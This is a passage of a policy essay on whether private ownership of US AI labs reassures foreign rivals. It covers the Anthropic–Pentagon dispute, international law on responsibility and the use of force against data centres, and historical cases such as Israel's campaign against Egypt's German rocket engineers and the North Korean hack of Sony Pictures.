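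Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had based it on two laws. On 27 August a judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was retaliating against the company for criticising it. The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish removing the model by 30 September.

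On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that the military could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not do national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic, which says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, asked for a rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

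The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

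A Chinese analyst could read the dispute as evidence that private ownership matters or that it doesn't. A lab refused the world's most powerful military and is still in business. But that military had already been using the lab's model, and could turn to three other labs with similar contracts. If each of the four labs independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance of all four refusing would be only about 6%. One lab's refusal would matter far more if it alone had a decisive system, but the government would then also have much more reason to force it to cooperate.

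Four days after the appeals court ruling, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to control their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire outside auditors, and assign a board committee to fix problems. As Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, the accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four commitments limits what the government may do with a model.

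On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. The director of national intelligence chairs it, the Pentagon's head of research is a vice chair, and Hegseth is a member. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will consider whether labs should have to report security breaches to the government. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, says the government wants ways to verify the labs' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

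Americans can reasonably see this as light oversight of a powerful industry, but abroad it may look like the start of a state programme run by intelligence and defence officials. Trump has also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", which makes it harder for foreign analysts to search American documents for signs of a superintelligence project.

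### Two keys or two triggers

A rival that wants a promise about how the United States will use AI now has to consider both the government and the lab. Patell and Guest's appendix offers a way to see why that could matter. In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and has signalled restraint, but might still turn aggressive later. The rival should hold back only if

chance of turning aggressive ≤ cost of conflict ÷ loss from being trampled.

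With the earlier figures of 20 for a strike and 100 for destruction, the rival should attack if the chance of hostile use is above 20%. Suppose it sees a 12% chance that the government will turn aggressive, and a separate 12% chance that the lab's owners will. If either could use the system alone, the chance of hostile use is about 23%, and the rival should attack. If hostile use needs both of them, the chance is only about 1.4%, and the rival is much safer than it would be with a state programme.

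So private ownership can reassure a foreign government if the lab can veto how its own government uses its AI. Anthropic's two restrictions would have given it something like a veto over two uses of Claude. The Pentagon rejected the principle, and the appeals court treated the company's ability to restrict Claude as grounds for calling the company a risk. This makes it harder for a foreign government to believe that a private lab has such a veto.

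Owners who wanted to use a decisive system for themselves would also have to deal with the host state, whose police, courts and power stations surround them. It would probably be the first state they had to overpower or deceive. A rival that feared the owners more than the host government would therefore do better to warn that government than to attack the lab.

Threats are more difficult when the host government isn't running the project. MIRI points out in its analysis of MAIM that a government may let companies press ahead because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. Washington can join the race just by leaving the labs alone, so a rival has to rely on compellence, which means using threats to make Washington step in.

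### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

International law distinguishes companies from states more clearly than frightened military leaders might. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as binding customary law.

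Article 5 covers a company that the law has empowered to do part of the government's job, such as a private firm that runs a prison. The state is responsible for what the company does in that role. Article 8 covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test to organised armed groups, and lawyers still argue about when each test applies.

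A Pentagon contract doesn't by itself make everything Anthropic does an act of the United States, and even state ownership wouldn't. If officials told a lab to break into a Chinese network, the United States would be responsible for the intrusion under Article 8. If soldiers used the lab's model to break in, the United States would be responsible even without Article 8, because armed forces are part of the state.

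A state is responsible only if it has also broken an international obligation. No general rule of international law forbids training a powerful model, so even if a rival proved that the United States controlled the lab, that alone wouldn't show that the United States had acted unlawfully.

The host has a separate duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice stated this in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a private smelter had done to farmland in the United States.

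This duty requires reasonable care, not perfect results. If Washington knew that a lab's agents were breaking into foreign computers and did nothing, the victim would have a serious argument. But governments disagree about how far the duty binds them in cyberspace. No international court has extended it from actual intrusions to the possible dangers of an unfinished model, which would be a much larger step.

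### What a frightened state may lawfully do

| Response | What must be true first | What the law allows | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful steps | Nothing | Refusing visas, or cutting trade that no treaty protects | Little |
| Countermeasures | The host has broken an obligation to the rival | Proportionate breaches, without force, to make the host comply | Whether secret cyber operations can qualify, since the rival must normally give warning |
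| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, with no other way to avert it | A breach that doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests | How near and certain the danger must be |
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, in many states' view, an imminent one | Necessary and proportionate force | How far "imminent" stretches |

A state can't justify sabotage as a countermeasure if the lab is simply training a model, because the host state hasn't broken any obligation. Necessity looks like a more promising defense, since it doesn't require the host to have done anything wrong. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's claim that necessity had justified abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain.

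A rival that puts the risk of disaster at 6% would easily fail that test. It would also have to show that talks couldn't help and that wrecking the lab wouldn't seriously harm an essential interest of the host state. Necessity can't excuse aggression, so the rival couldn't invoke it to justify a missile strike.

Whether building AI could amount to an imminent attack depends on the standard used. The traditional standard comes from an American diplomatic letter about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that leaves no time for deliberation. Some lawyers now argue that a state may act at its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is not about to begin. A rival could say that it would have no later chance to stop a model able to disable its nuclear forces within minutes.

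That argument still requires an attacker, and while a lab training a model has a possible capability, perhaps nobody has decided to use it against anyone. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The case for bombing a data centre would be weaker still if the lab sold most of its computing power to ordinary customers.

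### When a data centre becomes a military target

Once a war has begun, different rules govern what each side may attack. A civilian building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States hasn't joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but it accepts a similar test.

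Ownership hardly matters under that test. If a data centre is running a model that helps plan air strikes, the enemy may be entitled to attack the building, whoever owns it. A data centre used only to answer students' questions remains civilian, even if the state owns it.

Many data centres do both civilian and military work. An attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm. The loss of hospital records or payment systems could make an attack unlawful even if the military uses some of the servers. Iran cited military use as its reason for attacking Amazon's site in Bahrain, but such a claim would need evidence about that site.

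A training run is harder to classify because its military use lies in the future. The treaty covers an object's intended purpose as well as its present use, so a model built under contract for a weapons system could qualify as a military objective. Many general models will eventually have some military use, but if that possibility were enough, nearly every large data centre would be a target. The United States already defines military objectives more broadly than many of its allies do, including some economic assets that sustain a war effort. An enemy could use the same reasoning against American labs.

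### Israel and the rocket scientists

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets that German engineers had helped to build, and President Nasser boasted that they could hit any target south of Beirut. The programme belonged to the Egyptian state, but it depended on private experts and on suppliers in West Germany. Israel attacked some of these experts and suppliers and pressed the West German government to stop the rest.

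Ronen Bergman describes the campaign in *Rise and Kill First* (2018). Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the programme, disappeared in September 1962, and Bergman reports that Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, abducted and killed him. In November a parcel bomb maimed the secretary of a leading engineer, and another killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist, survived an attempt to shoot him in West Germany in February 1963.

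In March 1963 Swiss authorities arrested an Israeli agent and an Austrian accomplice who had threatened an engineer's daughter, which made the campaign public. Israel's parliament demanded that the West German government stop the German engineers' work. The government disapproved of the work but said it could not easily forbid private citizens to work abroad. German politicians discussed a law against it but didn't pass one.

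The campaign also caused trouble within Israel's government. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, wanted West German weapons and money and thought the Mossad's director, Isser Harel, was exaggerating the danger. Harel resigned, and over the next two years offers of good jobs in West Germany drew many of the engineers home. Egypt never acquired an accurate missile.

Private status didn't protect these men. It probably made them easier to attack, since they travelled without bodyguards and killing a businessman offended Bonn less than bombing a ministry would have. It also gave Bonn an excuse for doing little. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of fear, job offers and Egypt's technical problems, but the job offers didn't require murder or risk a diplomatic crisis.

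A rival pressing the US government would start from a worse position than Israel did with West Germany. West Germany gained nothing from Egypt's rockets and wanted better relations with Israel, while the US government wants its labs to succeed. A leading lab also has far more specialists than Egypt's programme did, and it would still have its model weights and written methods if it lost any of them. West Germany's tolerance of Israel's actions is also a poor guide to how the US would respond, because memories of the Holocaust made West Germany unusually reluctant to punish Israel.

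### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014 staff at Sony Pictures in California found that hackers had disabled their computers. The hackers had stolen unreleased films, emails and employees' personal data, and wiped many machines. They objected to *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. On 16 December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. Large cinema chains dropped the film, and on 17 December Sony cancelled its Christmas release.

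The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, 25 days after the attack became visible. North Korea denied it. President Obama said that Sony had made a mistake by giving way, and promised a proportionate response. Sony then released the film online and in several hundred cinemas. On 2 January the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten people. Obama called the attack "cybervandalism", not an act of war. North Korea's internet failed for several hours in December, but the American government never publicly claimed responsibility.

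The case gives some support to the idea that attacking a company is less risky than attacking a government. The United States would probably have responded more harshly if North Korea had wiped the Pentagon's computers. But it still treated the attack on Sony Pictures as its own concern, even though the target was a private company owned by a Japanese group.

Sony's managers also gave in faster than a government probably would have. They had to think about cinema audiences, employees and lawsuits, and they yielded within a day to a threat that couldn't have moved Obama. A lab's managers might likewise pause a training run after threats to their staff or customers. But the pause might not last, since the host state could offer protection and press them to resume, much as Obama's criticism added to the pressure on Sony to release its film.

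The United States imposed sanctions in January 2015 after North Korea wiped computers at Sony Pictures over the film *The Interview*. A rival would be unwise to expect only similar sanctions for wiping a leading AI lab's computers. Nobody's security depended on the film, but in 2026 the Pentagon has contracts with leading labs, and the president describes AI as a contest that the United States must win.
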